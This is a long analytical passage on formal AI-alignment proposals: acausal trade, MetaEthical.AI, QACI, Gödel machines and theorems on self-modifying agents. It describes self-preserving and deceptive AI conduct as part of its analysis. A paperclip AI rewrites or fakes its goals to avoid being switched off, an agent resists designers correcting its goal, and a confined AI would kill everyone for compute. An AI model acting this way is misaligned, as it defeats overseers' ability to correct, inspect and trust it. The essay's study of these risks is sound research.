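Self-modification might not fix this. In a LessWrong exchange, a commenter argued that an AI which starts with causal decision theory has an incentive to become an agent that makes acausal deals, because future agents may predict its behavior and reward it. But the incentive applies only to deals that start after the AI modifies itself, so it gives the AI no reason to honor a bargain with H or with aliens who decided long ago.

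Other critics doubt that the offer would be large enough. Nate Soares, whom Matolcsi answers, argues that decision theory will not save us. He thinks it is a mistake to expect agents to be kind to each other merely because they take logical dependence into account. Another participant asked who would trade on our behalf. People today can't make their decisions depend on those of aliens, so the trader would probably have to be a friendly AI in a world where people had solved alignment.

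That friendly AI would also have to simulate the right unfriendly AI. One argument is that if simulators pick their targets from a distribution with *N* bits of entropy, the unfriendly AI should consider a simulation about 2^*N* times less likely than the real world. If the simulators offer it a reward as valuable as everything it controls, it would give up at most a fraction 2^(−*N*) of its real resources. With *N* = 20 and 10^11 galaxies, that is nearly 100,000 galaxies. With *N* = 60, it is about 9,000 stars. Even 9,000 stars could support everyone now alive, so the argument limits how much the unfriendly AI would give up but doesn't prove that the amount would be too small. But nobody knows *N*, and a few hundred bits would reduce the amount to nothing.

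Christiano's AI is in a better position because its goal specifies its trading partner, so it does not have to guess which of countless agents might reward it. It also has no other goal that competes with the reward.

### Whether the partners care about people

Bostrom's scheme would fail if alien civilizations usually lost control of their AIs, since those AIs would have little reason to favor us. He hopes that some would respect the biological civilizations that produce superintelligences, or would care about the individuals who already exist. He also proposes filters that accept only partners with promising origins. For instance, if AIs that began as brain emulations were friendlier than those that came from genetic algorithms, our AI could count only cookies built by emulation-based AIs. He doesn't endorse the claim that they are friendlier, and nobody has evidence about the values of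 alien AIs.

His calculation also assumes that the values of the remaining aliens are, on balance, indifferent to humans. If hostile aliens had as much influence as friendly ones, they could buy a hundred galaxies and fill them with suffering. Another hundred good galaxies would not make up for that, especially for someone whose values are resource-satiable. One participant in a debate about such trades argued on evolutionary grounds that a love of torture is probably rare. Another replied that this argument does not apply to possible beings that did not evolve.

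Christiano worried that his definition of H was open to this kind of outside influence, because agents in simulated universes might take control of the search for the volunteer. Bostrom would deliberately give such agents influence and hope that a few would use it to benefit us. This makes sense as a fallback for an AI that would otherwise turn everything into paperclips. It is harder to justify in an AI whose main goal might already be good enough, because the designers would be giving influence to agents they know nothing about.

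### The 2013 objection about threats

An agent that responds to promises from distant agents may also respond to their threats. In 2013, a LessWrong contributor claimed to have found a new argument against Christiano's approach and reported that Christiano agreed it was serious. The contributor did not state the argument because it drew on "basilisks", a topic LessWrong banned at the time. The term comes from Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that would punish people who knew it might exist but did not help create it.

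Some readers said they had thought of X themselves, and at least one agreed it was a weakness. Another had worked out a version of it but considered that version too speculative to be the proposal's biggest problem. A third suggested that if the basilisk idea was correct, every indirect approach seemed bound to fail, though a direct one might still work.

Other replies discussed threats more openly. One writer said that blackmail could let a remote attacker take control of an AI whose designers had not prepared for it. The risk would apply to any AI that takes logical dependence into account, whether or not its goal is indirect, and even to a causal AI that meets agents able to make credible commitments. The writer said nobody yet knew how to describe an arrangement in which blackmail never benefits the blackmailer.

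One participant doubted that anyone could separate blackmail from ordinary bargaining. People may use the word for bargains that strike them as very unfair. In that case, the solution is to learn to bargain well and avoid strong opponents until then. The participant thought that researchers inside the goal definition could take this precaution as well as we could. The participant saw a greater danger in a mistake in the outer AI's decision theory, which might cause it to lose a bargain and effectively abandon the goal the researchers were working out.

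Nobody outside those private discussions can evaluate X itself. The danger that the replies describe matters for any plan that relies on acausal trade, not only for indirect specifications. An alien could offer to build a cookie if our AI complies, or threaten to withhold one if our AI refuses, and the two possible values of U2 can be the same in both cases. Bostrom's rule that only cookies built specifically for our AI count would remove some threats, since it excludes cookies that aliens would have made anyway. But an alien could still threaten something that U1 values.

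An AI might protect itself from threats by self-modification. One commenter objected to Nelson's deterrence scheme on the grounds that a rogue AI has an incentive to make itself unable to understand such threats before it first looks at the outside world. Anyone who simulated it would then find that threats had no effect. Another commenter replied that the threatener might carry out the threat anyway, which could make the self-modification a bad idea. If Christiano's AI went further and stopped considering how any distant agent would respond to its choices, it would also ignore H, and H could no longer persuade the AI to replace itself.

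## Two later attempts to write the goal out in full

Christiano's and Bostrom's proposals give an AI a reason to follow somebody else's values without describing those values. Two later projects tried to define the AI's goal in much more detail. MetaEthical.AI, which the philosopher and programmer June Ku released in 2019, is a program that takes models of human brains and returns a utility function. The question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), which the European non-profit Orthogonal adopted as its main project in 2023, defines the answer a real person would have given to a question they were never asked.

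### How Ku's program reads a brain

*Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (Ku, 2019) describes the project as "AIXI for Friendliness" because, like AIXI, it assumes unlimited computation. Ku also assumes a complete causal model of the world, including the adult human brains in it. The program is written in setlX, a little-known language whose operations follow set theory, so the code also serves as a mathematical definition. Ku preferred setlX to ordinary mathematical notation partly because a compiler can check code for bugs.

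A brain model of this kind contains only causes and effects, such as one cell making another more likely to fire. To find beliefs and preferences in it, the program searches for a decision algorithm, a set of rules by which degrees of belief and preferences lead to choices. The algorithm must have the same causal structure as the brain, so that when one brain state leads to another, the matching algorithm state leads to the matching next state. It should compress the person's behavior, accounting for much of it with a short description. It should also be charitable, portraying the person as coherent and good at pursuing their aims, as far as the other conditions allow.

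At this point the program has found states that work like beliefs, but not what the beliefs are about. Ku starts with sense data, which refer only to their own occurrence, and builds everything else from them using logic and causation. A thought about a dog might be interpreted as a thought about whatever causes a certain pattern of sights and sounds.

A LessWrong reader objected that what a state is about depends on the world outside the head. The same metal spring and switch would have the goal of warming a room if connected to a heater, and of cooling it if connected to an air conditioner. Ku replied that very simple systems refer only to their own sensory states, but that a brain refers to outside things when "the cause of this sensation" explains its reasoning better than "this sensation" does.

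The reader then asked who the explanation was better for. A being that knew the position of every particle could predict people perfectly without attributing any beliefs to them, so someone would have to tell it to describe people by their own standards. Ku's program partly answers this objection, because it searches only among decision algorithms and so can't return a list of particles. But many decision algorithms may fit the same brain, and the choice between them depends on how the code balances compression against charity.

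### From what people want to what they should want

An AI that maximized people's present preferences would also serve their prejudices and mistakes. Ku therefore looks for the higher-order standards people use to decide what to value or how to make decisions. Someone might want to humiliate a rival but also believe that a desire is worth having only if it survives calm reflection. The program tries to infer what that person would want after applying the standard well.

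Ku first tried to extract such standards from the brain and apply them directly, but concluded that brains are too messy. The program instead simulates many possible continuations of the brain and combines the values they end up with. A continuation gets more weight the better it satisfies the person's own standards, and less if anything else changed the person's values along the way. Ku calls the absence of such distortion "agential identity". The table shows invented scores for three continuations of the person with the rival, and the weight each continuation gets when its scores are multiplied.

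| Continuation | Meets the person's standards | Agential identity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person reflects and drops the grudge | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Nothing changes | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| A head injury makes the person cruel | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

When a reader asked how to tell a distortion from a legitimate change of taste, Ku answered that a distortion is any change that does not come from satisfying higher-order standards. This definition gives the code something definite to compute, but it is less helpful for people whose higher-order standards have nothing to do with the change.

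The last step combines the idealized values of several people into one ranking of outcomes. A reader pointed out that a ranking can put A above B and B above C without settling whether B is better than an even chance of A or C. An AI that is unsure what its actions will lead to constantly faces such choices. Ku agreed and planned to make each person's utility function rank gambles as well as outcomes. The reader also noticed that the compromise between people can change if the program treats two outcomes as one. Ku's first version assumes that the division into outcomes is supplied, perhaps by an oracle or by the AI's own model of the world.

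### Whether the program assumes too much about ethics

Another reader asked how the design compared with Christiano's, which the reader liked because it relies less on a particular view of metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true). Ku's program is built on the theory that what people ought to value follows from their own higher-order standards, so if that theory is wrong, the AI's goal is wrong too. In Christiano's design, the volunteer could instead study the theory for a thousand years and then reject it.

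Ku replied that simulating an entire person reproduces their biases along with their moral reasoning, and shared other critics' worries about madness and value drift. Ku thought it cleaner to work out what moral reasoning is and extrapolate from that alone. With so much at stake, Ku would not trust any human's morality, since even the most virtuous people in history had glaring flaws.

This reply overstates the difference between the two designs, because Ku's program also simulates continuations of the whole brain. The program is then meant to give little weight to continuations driven by biases, which is an improvement only if its scoring can identify them.

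The same reader suspected that people's fundamental norms leave many moral questions open, and that competition for status settles many of those questions. Many people might therefore want to freeze their moral views against further reflection. Ku answered that the program disregards views that a person's deeper standards do not endorse. This resolves the problem of people wanting to freeze their views, but where their standards leave a moral question open, the program's answer will depend on which continuations it simulates and how it weights them.

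### What the code settles and what it leaves to the AI

Ku knew of only one step that no computer could carry out (finding the length of the shortest program that produces some data), and a finite approximation could replace it. The other steps would eventually finish, but they require checking how each brain would respond to every possible input. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, so even if each could only be on or off, one eye could send the brain any of 2^1,000,000 different inputs in a single moment.

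Code for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one, so Ku had automated tests for about 42 per cent of the procedures, mostly for the easier ones and on simple cases. Ku expected the remaining bugs to be fairly minor. But a small coding error in a utility function could be disastrous. For example, reversing a single comparison could make the AI seek the outcome people like least.

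The code thus specifies exactly what the AI should maximize, apart from any bugs, but the AI has to find out what that is. Ku expected a real AI to make its best guess from all kinds of data about people, with the definition specifying what it had to guess. One admirer of the project thought a version with heuristic models instead of perfect ones could conceivably be enough for a friendly AI.

An AI that misjudged someone's values could correct itself as it learned more. But if the definition were wrong, the AI would judge any proposed correction by that same definition. Ku was aware that a metaethical theory in code might be brittle, and suggested checking whether it matches what people mean by "ought". Ku hoped a later design would give the AI a theory that starts out adequate and revises itself until it is correct, but an operator could not count on this to repair the 2019 program after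 launch.

### Why behavior and simplicity do not determine values

Charity might seem an optional refinement in Ku's search, since compression already favors good explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed why a search for someone's values needs more than compression. They consider an AI that knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. It wants to infer the person's reward function R, which scores each action in each situation. The person's complete pattern of behavior is the policy π. A planner *p* represents all the person's rationality and biases by turning the reward function into the policy:

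*p*(R) = π.

The AI knows the policy π and has to work out both the planner *p* and the reward function R. But for any reward function, some planner turns it into π. Suppose a woman eats cake every afternoon. She may love cake and act on it, want to avoid cake but have a weak will, or hate cake and always do the opposite of what she wants. All three explanations predict the same behavior, and the AI can't tell them apart by watching her for longer, because it already predicts everything she will do.

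A wrong guess can have very bad results. The regret of a course of action is how much less reward it earns than the best possible course of action. Mindermann and Armstrong use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the AI does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

When explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, and the universal prior also favors simpler ones. For values, this preference can lead to useless explanations, and Mindermann and Armstrong describe three.

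| Planner | Reward function | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the policy whatever the reward function | 0 for everything | The person wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what the person does, 0 for anything else | People want exactly what they do |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what the person does, 0 for anything else | People do exactly what they least want |

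A few lines of code can build each of these three explanations from the policy, so they are close to the minimum length. No explanation can be much shorter than the policy, because it has to contain enough information to reproduce it. An explanation that people would find reasonable must also specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In experiments on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If accounting for such details takes 500 extra bits, the universal prior gives the reasonable explanation 2^500 times less weight.

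The claim about reasonable explanations is a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of "reasonable". Mindermann and Armstrong support it by pointing out that judgments of what is irrational vary between cultures, between people and within one person over time, so they must contain information that is not in the behavior. The results also depend on choosing a sensible programming language. Someone could rig a language so that the right explanation was one symbol long, but they would have to know the right explanation first.

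They also prove that reversing both *p* and R turns any explanation into one of about the same length with the opposite reward function. The two lengths can still differ by some bits, so simplicity might favor one explanation over the other, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it favors the right one.

### Whether the result applies to a brain scan

Mindermann and Armstrong proved their results for behavior, but Ku's program also has access to the brain. *Learning human preferences*, a later post that builds on the paper, separates three kinds of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers what the agent does in each situation. White-box knowledge adds the mechanism inside, and structured white-box knowledge adds labels that say which parts of the mechanism are beliefs, preferences and so on. The post argues that simplicity is a good guide for inferring the mechanism from behavior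 but a poor one for inferring the labels from the mechanism. For example, one could label almost the whole brain an "action selector" and treat its beliefs and preferences as wires that pass information along. This labeling is simpler than a sensible one because it doesn't have to specify where one part ends and the next begins.

A commenter on the post answered that separating preferences from the rest of a description can make it shorter. For example, when two hockey teams switch sides for the second period, it is easier to say that each now wants to score at the other end than to describe every player's new movements. Someone replied that this may be easier only for observers who already understand people as we do, and that researchers should test it.

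So the result does extend to a method that reads the brain's structure, if the method can use only simplicity to identify which parts are preferences. Extra assumptions can supply the missing information. *Learning human preferences* suggests assuming, for instance, that preferences change more slowly than beliefs and that shouting with a red face indicates anger. A few such assumptions might be enough, or people's beliefs, preferences and biases might be too tangled for even a long list to separate them.

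Ku's requirement of charity is an assumption of this kind, which Mindermann and Armstrong call normative. By itself, it rules out only the last explanation in the table. In the other two, the person never makes a mistake, because they either want nothing or want exactly what they do. The program has to reject these explanations because they leave out how the brain works. When a person who wants cake learns that the bakery is closed, they go to another shop, because their belief has changed while their desire for cake stays the same. It seems plausible that Ku's conditions would together favor an algorithm that separates beliefs from desires in this way, but Ku's tests on simple cases can't confirm this for a human brain.

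### Asking a question that nobody asked

Christiano's definition lets the person say what matters, so it doesn't have to separate their wishes from their mistakes. QACI, which Tamsin Leake describes in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, takes the same approach. *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (carado, 2023) divides the work into writing a formal goal that would lead to a good world and designing an AI that takes a formal goal as input and pursues it. QACI was Orthogonal's best candidate for the goal.

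Before anyone launches the AI, a person has a computer generate a random file, perhaps several gigabytes long, and opens it at once. The file actually contains noise, so nothing more happens. If it had contained a question, the person would have spent about a week on it and saved an answer. The AI's goal refers to that hypothetical answer.

To make this exact, a mathematical definition has to find the file in the universe and change its contents. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, start with a universal quantum computer that runs every program, and assume one of them is our universe. They weight step *n* of the computation in proportion to 1/(*n* + 1)², so later steps get less weight. If the weight instead halved at every step, a world that appears after 10^60 steps would have a weight of 2^(−10^60), which is effectively zero. Under the inverse-square weighting,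 its weight is about 10^(−120), which is small but about the same as the weight of a 400-bit program. Leake concedes that the exact formula is somewhat arbitrary, and a reader doubted that an appeal to simplicity could justify it.

The definition then searches for pairs of programs, *f* and *g*. Let *w* be the complete state of a world at one moment, *q* the random file, and τ everything in the world except the file. The first program separates the two:

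*f*(*w*) = (*q*, τ).

The second puts the world back together with a different file *q*′ of the same length, which contains the question:

*w*′ = *g*(*q*′, τ).

For any *q*′, applying *f* to the new world *w*′ must give back *q*′ and τ. Many pairs pass this test, including some that are badly wrong. For example, *g* might insert the question and also replace the person with someone else. Leake and Persson therefore give more weight to pairs that are short, run quickly, and produce altered worlds that share as much of their past as possible with the original.

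Next, the definition runs *w*′ forward and searches for the person's answer. If any text could count, the search would pick whichever text is easiest to find, which might be a row of zeros. The person therefore has to sign the answer by attaching a string of 2^31 bits (about 268 megabytes), which a slow hash function computes from the answer and the question together. This makes the signed answer very unlikely to exist anywhere unless someone made it on purpose. For each possible answer, the definition computes the signed version and checks whether it appears in the future of *w*′. It favors the earliest matches, which is meant to find the person's answer before a later AI can plant another.

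Two more files, which Leake and Persson call observations, help identify our world. Someone creates one before the random file and one after it, and they might contain a copy of Wikipedia or a language model. They also give the AI something to reason from. In the hash objection to Christiano's definition, the AI had no idea where its data came from. An AI with an encyclopedia in its goal could recognize human beings in it.

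### A long reflection in one-week pieces

Nobody could decide in a week how to rate everything a powerful AI might do, but the answer can be a mathematical expression that calls QACI again with another question. The first file might read "return a good scoring of actions". The person could spend the week making notes, then return an expression that puts the notes into the file and calls QACI again. The second call starts at the same moment as the first, with the same person opening the file, except that the file now contains the notes.

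A chain of 52,000 calls would give a thousand years of work by someone who never ages more than a week. This is an advantage over Christiano's proposal, in which the simulated person may have to live with an unlimited computer for as long as the deliberation takes. The expression can also include calculations of any size, which gives the person a substitute for that computer. Values can still drift through the notes, which might become more persuasive at every step without becoming sounder.

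One of Leake's characters worries that a truck might hit the person during one of the weeks. If such accidents ruined 1 per cent of weeks, a chain of 1,000 calls would have about one chance in 23,000 of finishing. Leake therefore arranges the calls in a network, so that later calls can ignore a failed one and use the others. If each step used three calls whose failures were independent, the chain would finish 99.9 per cent of the time. The network protects against accidents, but not against a mistake that the same person makes every time.

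The choice of whose judgment to use matters more here than in Ku's program, which combines many people's values. One commenter was 60 per cent confident that almost everyone, including Mao Zedong, would reach nearly the same values if they were rational enough and had a good enough decision theory, but conceded that the plan has a huge problem if this is wrong.

### One action, then a successor

The last answer in the chain is a function that gives every possible action a score between 0 and 1. The AI outputs the action it expects to score best, then halts. The operators might run this output as a command on a Linux computer. Leake expects the command to build and launch a second, better AI.

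QACI thus closely resembles the 2012 commenter's suggestion, since the first AI's only task is to replace itself with another. Like Christiano's later definition U′(*a*), QACI gives each action its own score, so the AI only has to guess which score is highest and doesn't need to account for logical dependence. The AI also has no way to bargain with the person who sets the scores. It never needs to care about people, because the scoring function, if it is right, gives higher scores to creating a successor that does.

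This indifference is dangerous until the handover. Leake says the first AI would, if it could, kill everyone to get more computing power for its mathematical problem. The operators must therefore confine it so strictly that it can affect the world only through its one output. Leake leaves open how to do this. Earlier in the dialogue, Leake suggests that an AI that finds it hard to predict people could ask some of them. A confined AI that acts only once can't do this, so it has to rely on the observations.

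A commenter objected that such an AI would probably have to be strongly superintelligent before it worked. A somewhat superhuman AI that shared our morality could use biotechnology or computer security to make the world safer, and leave the harder problems for later. QACI's first AI must instead write a reliable, self-improving successor at the first attempt. The commenter would prefer a plan that starts working at a low level of ability, so that people could increase its power only as far as they needed. This is a serious objection to any scheme in which the AI's first useful act is to replace itself, because the operators cannot test the AI on a small task first.

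### When the definition finds the wrong file

The definition averages the scoring functions from all the places where it may have found the file. Leake distinguishes naive errors, which pick out a random pattern somewhere, from adversarial ones, in which an alien or earthly AI has planted a false file or answer, and hopes that the naive errors will cancel out. For example, 60 per cent of the weight might be on the right person, who gives a score of 1 to a successor that serves people and 0.5 to one that serves an adversary but leaves people a reserve to live in. Naive errors give both successors an average of 0.5, while the adversary gives 0 to the first and 1 to the second.

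| Successor | Other 40% is random errors | Other 40% is one adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Serves people | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Serves the adversary, with a reserve for people | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The adversary gets its way, despite having only a minority of the weight, by proposing something the person finds tolerable. The person could prevent this by giving the reserve a score below 1/3, but would have to foresee the problem. Leake suggests replacing the average with Rose, a bargaining rule designed to resist threats, and hopes that the people in the intervals will find a decision theory that removes the worry.

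The definition favors simple programs, so agents in other universes might imitate the data it looks for, which is much the same danger the universal prior faces. The large random file and the penalty for slow programs make imitation harder. But in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, every possible file occurs in some branch of the universe. Leake was unsure whether hostile AIs could use this to forge any file, and asked for help from someone who understood the physics better. Leake lists as unsolved the problem that someone might launch a dangerous AI during the imagined week, and that AI could then write the answer.

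### Correcting QACI after launch

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic argued that controlling an AI requires both detection and correction. Leake replied that plans like QACI do not involve either, at least not in the critic's sense, because an aligned AI would foresee a failure and choose a better policy. In response, *the control problem unsolved or unsolvable* argued that any formal scheme needs feedback once it has to work in the real world.

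The critic's worry seems justified for the first AI, because it acts once and leaves no time to notice a mistake. Within the definition, the person in a later interval can correct some errors by repairing the notes from an earlier one. The person could also give high scores only to actions that build a corrigible successor, so that people could fix mistakes afterwards. But both remedies work only if the definition identifies the right person. If a coding error made it use somebody else's file, the operators would find out only from what the successor did.

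When it started, Orthogonal expected to make significant progress within months to years. The mathematics it published in 2023 is a draft, and some parts are only requirements. For example, Leake and Persson state what the slow hash function must do but do not construct one. They offer their model of physics as a sketch, and Leake asked readers to look for flaws. The second half of the plan, an AI that reliably pursues a formal goal, is missing, and Leake thinks it is too dangerous to discuss in public.

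A reader asked Orthogonal to try QACI on easier problems, such as designing an AI that makes as many diamonds as possible. This would be useful even on paper. Chemists already know what a diamond is, so if the definition still led to the wrong result, the fault would probably lie in how it finds the file or the answer, rather than in anyone's understanding of human values.

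## When a rational agent changes its own goals

QACI's first AI and Christiano's outer AI will hand control to a different agent only if doing so serves their own goals. Omohundro's informal argument suggests that most goals are better served by not doing so. Mathematical models of agents that can rewrite themselves show more exactly when changing goals serves an agent's current goal.

### A machine that rewrites itself after a proof

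Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine, a proof searcher and a list of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, what the machine knows about its environment, and its utility function. The searcher looks for a possible rewrite together with a proof that

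*u*(switch now) > *u*(keep searching),

where *u* is the expected utility from that moment on. When it finds such a proof, the machine runs the rewrite.

The right-hand side of the inequality includes every rewrite that the searcher might find later. If waiting for a larger improvement were better than taking a small one now, the inequality would be false, and a machine with sound axioms could not prove it. The left-hand side includes everything the new code would go on to do, so a rewrite that leads to a disastrous later rewrite also fails the test. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but they also need to be true, because a machine with false axioms about its environment could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

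No rule protects a Gödel machine's goal. As Schmidhuber notes, the machine may change its utility function if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. If the best it can do is press one lever forever, it might even give up its ability to reason by deleting its proof searcher so that it can press faster. The Gödel machine therefore supports the basic idea that an agent can replace its goal when doing so serves that goal.

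The difficulty is finding the proof. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore some rewrites that would help it. It only has to prove which of the two utilities is larger, without calculating either, and this is often easier for a limited rewrite than for a total one. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a robot has an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8:30. It can prove that it should leave for the shops now without working out the best route or tomorrow's plans.

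To replace itself with a friendly AI, a Gödel machine with Christiano's U as its goal would have to rewrite itself completely. It would first have to prove that *r*, the probability that H rewards replacement, is greater than *s*, the probability that H does the opposite, starting from axioms about brain scans and an unlimited computer. Designers could shorten the proof by adding an axiom about what people like H would reward, but then the machine would be relying on the designers' guess.

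The search could also take a very long time. The searcher tries programs that generate proofs, and gives each a share of the running time that shrinks with the program's length. If the right program gets a millionth of the time and needs to run for one second, the search takes on the order of a million seconds, or about 12 days. In a programming language with ten instructions, each instruction added to that program can make the search ten times longer.

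Schmidhuber also considers a looser test, under which the machine rewrites itself once it proves that the change will not make things worse. This test would be dangerous with a faulty goal. If H froze the terminal and U were zero whatever the AI did, every rewrite would pass, and the machine would run the first one it managed to analyze. Under the strict test, no rewrite would pass, so the machine would stay as it was.

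### Three ways to judge a future self

Everitt and colleagues studied agents that do not need proofs because they can calculate expected utilities directly. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also any policy (its complete pattern of behavior) or utility function for the next step. This freedom exaggerates what a real agent could do, but a guarantee against harmful rewrites by such an agent also covers less capable ones.

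Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ gives later steps less weight:

V = *u*₁ + γ*u*₂ + γ²*u*₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that gets 1 at every step has a total of 1/(1 − γ) = 10, the highest possible.

Suppose a chess-playing agent submits its moves as text and gets rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that changes its utility function to one that always returns 1. Whether it submits that command depends on how its designers defined the value of the future. A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its present function but predicts its future actions as if the function had not changed. A realistic agent also uses its present function, but correctly predicts what the changed agent would do.

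For illustration, let the agent expect 0.5 per step while it tries to win, and 0.1 per step once it no longer cares.

| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of switching to "always 1" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | Keeps its goal |

The 1.4 consists of 0.5 for the current move and 0.9 for all the later ones.

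Everitt and colleagues prove a general theorem for each type of agent. A hedonistic agent can always reach the maximum by switching to a utility function that always returns 1, so no other policy does better. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep receiving that utility. An ignorant agent gives the same value to two plans that differ only in whether it modifies itself, so it may damage itself by accident.

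The proof for the realistic agent assumes that its current policy is optimal by its original utility function. Choosing a successor that would act suboptimally after some possible observation would lower the agent's expected utility, because the agent gives every observation a positive probability. An optimal policy therefore chooses only successors that act optimally, and the same reasoning applies to their successors.

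The agent can still rewrite itself any number of times, or even adopt a different utility function, provided that the new agent's actions are just as good according to the original utility function. The theorem covers only the situations that the agent reaches, so a successor may contain terrible plans for situations that never arise. The theorem also does not rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to make it report false wins.

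A self-replacement scheme needs a realistic agent. A hedonistic outer AI would set its own utility to 1 and ignore H. An ignorant one would expect any successor, friendly or hostile, to act as it does now. But Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist if its designers discover a mistake in its original goal and try to change it. If it was supposed to learn its values over time, it may modify itself to stop learning.

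### Agents that are almost rational

Real agents make mistakes. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, considered an agent whose plan at the start is within a small amount ε of the best possible expected utility. If it can rewrite itself, its expected loss from step *t* onward can be as large as

min(ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

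The proof is that, viewed from the first step, a loss of δ at step *t* has weight γ^(*t*−1), so the agent may accept it whenever γ^(*t*−1)δ is no more than ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the limit on δ grows with *t* as follows.

| Step | Largest expected loss from then on, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 |

The loss can come close to this limit. Tětek and colleagues describe a chain of policies in which each hands over to the next. With these numbers, the first 66 policies take the right action and all later ones take the wrong action. The first agent accepts this arrangement because its total loss from the wrong actions, discounted to the start, is less than 0.01.

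A fixed program could also be written to stop working after step 66, so the comparison with agents that cannot rewrite themselves depends on assuming that those agents stay within ε of the best choice at every step. This assumption is reasonable if they make a new decision each time with the same small error. It can fail for an agent that chooses its own successors, because the agent at step 1 can determine what kind of agent acts at step 67.

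Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and that not every such agent will deteriorate. The loss doesn't matter to someone who cares as little about the distant future as the agent does, but it does matter if the designers introduced discounting only to make the calculations manageable.

By contrast, if an agent optimizes perfectly but its utility function is wrong by at most ε at every step of every possible history, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), and this limit does not grow as the agent rewrites itself. The factor of 2 arises because the agent may overrate its chosen policy by up to ε/(1 − γ) and underrate the best one by the same amount. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the agent loses at most 0.2 out of a possible 10. Small errors in its predictions can cause larger losses because they accumulate from step to step. If each prediction is off by up to 0.01, the limit is about 1.65.

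This result supports using a crude specification only if the specification is nearly right everywhere, and the goal of counting smiles is not. An error of 0.5 already raises the limit on the loss to 10, the largest loss possible.

Christiano's U is a single number without discounting, so the growing loss does not carry over directly to his proposal. A small error could still prevent the handover. Replacing itself gives the AI *r* − *s* more utility than staying as it is, so an AI that settles for any option within 0.01 of the best is certain to replace itself only if *r* − *s* is more than 0.01.

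Tětek and colleagues also report a correction to the theorem about realistic agents, which they say holds with probability 1 rather than for every sequence of observations. The correction makes no difference in the model as both papers define it, because every finite sequence of observations has a positive probability.

### The assumption that decides

Everitt et al. and Tětek et al. both assume "modification independence", which means that the agent's utility and its surroundings depend on its ordinary actions but not on its changes to itself. A perfectly rational agent then cannot gain anything by changing its goal, because the original agent could do whatever a successor would do, with the same result.

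This assumption can fail if H depends on the AI's code. Suppose two AIs behave identically, but only one has really adopted a friendly goal. If H outputs 1 for that AI and 0 for the other, utility depends on the rewrite itself, and the theorem about realistic agents no longer applies. The AI then compares its options as usual and replaces itself if *r* is greater than *s*.

If H rewarded only good behavior, the AI could earn the full reward by acting as a friendly AI would while keeping its original goal. It might still choose to replace itself, because building a friendly system could be easier than imitating one forever, but the models leave out this difference in effort. The reward has to depend on what the AI has become, as well as on what it does, to ensure that a crude goal favors replacement over imitation.

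The formal results therefore count against the 2012 commenter's suggestion if modification independence holds, but allow it if that assumption fails in the right way. They do not show that a designer can make the assumption fail that way with a short definition, and in Christiano's proposal H has to bring this about.

### Changing a goal to make a promise credible

The assumption also fails if other agents treat an AI differently after inspecting its goal. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström imagine a paperclip maximizer that reaches human-level intelligence and realizes that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to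 paperclips and to what the programmers want. Later it adds the flourishing of humanity and makes its code easier to read. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips when it becomes powerful enough to do so.

The reasoning is similar to that in a simple game between the AI and a person called Alice, who can be nice or mean to it. Suppose the AI gains 10 points of utility if Alice is nice, and it promises her a reward that would use up 3 of them. Once she has been nice, the AI does better by keeping the reward, because it ends up with 10 points instead of 7. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the AI gets nothing. Now suppose the AI first changes its goals so that it loses 5 points if it breaks its promise. Breaking the promise would then leave it with 5 points, and giving her the reward would leave it with 7. Alice can now trust the AI, and even by its old goals it gets 7 points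 instead of nothing.

Miller and colleagues give three conditions that they expect to hold in most such cases:

- The AI expects to do better by its old utility function if it changes to the new one.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

The last condition makes heavy demands on the people doing the inspection. The paperclip agent expects 1,000,000 paperclips with its own goal but only 20,000 with the goal of human welfare. Suppose the programmers will switch it off, so that it makes no paperclips at all, unless they believe it has adopted the new goal. If they always recognize an honest change but a fake one gets past them with probability *f*, then

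honest change: 20,000

fake change: *f* × 1,000,000.

The agent prefers to be honest only if *f* is below 0.02, so the programmers must catch more than 98 per cent of fakes. If they asked only for a mixed goal that still allowed 500,000 paperclips, catching more than half would be enough. The more the new goal differs from the old one, the better the inspection has to be.

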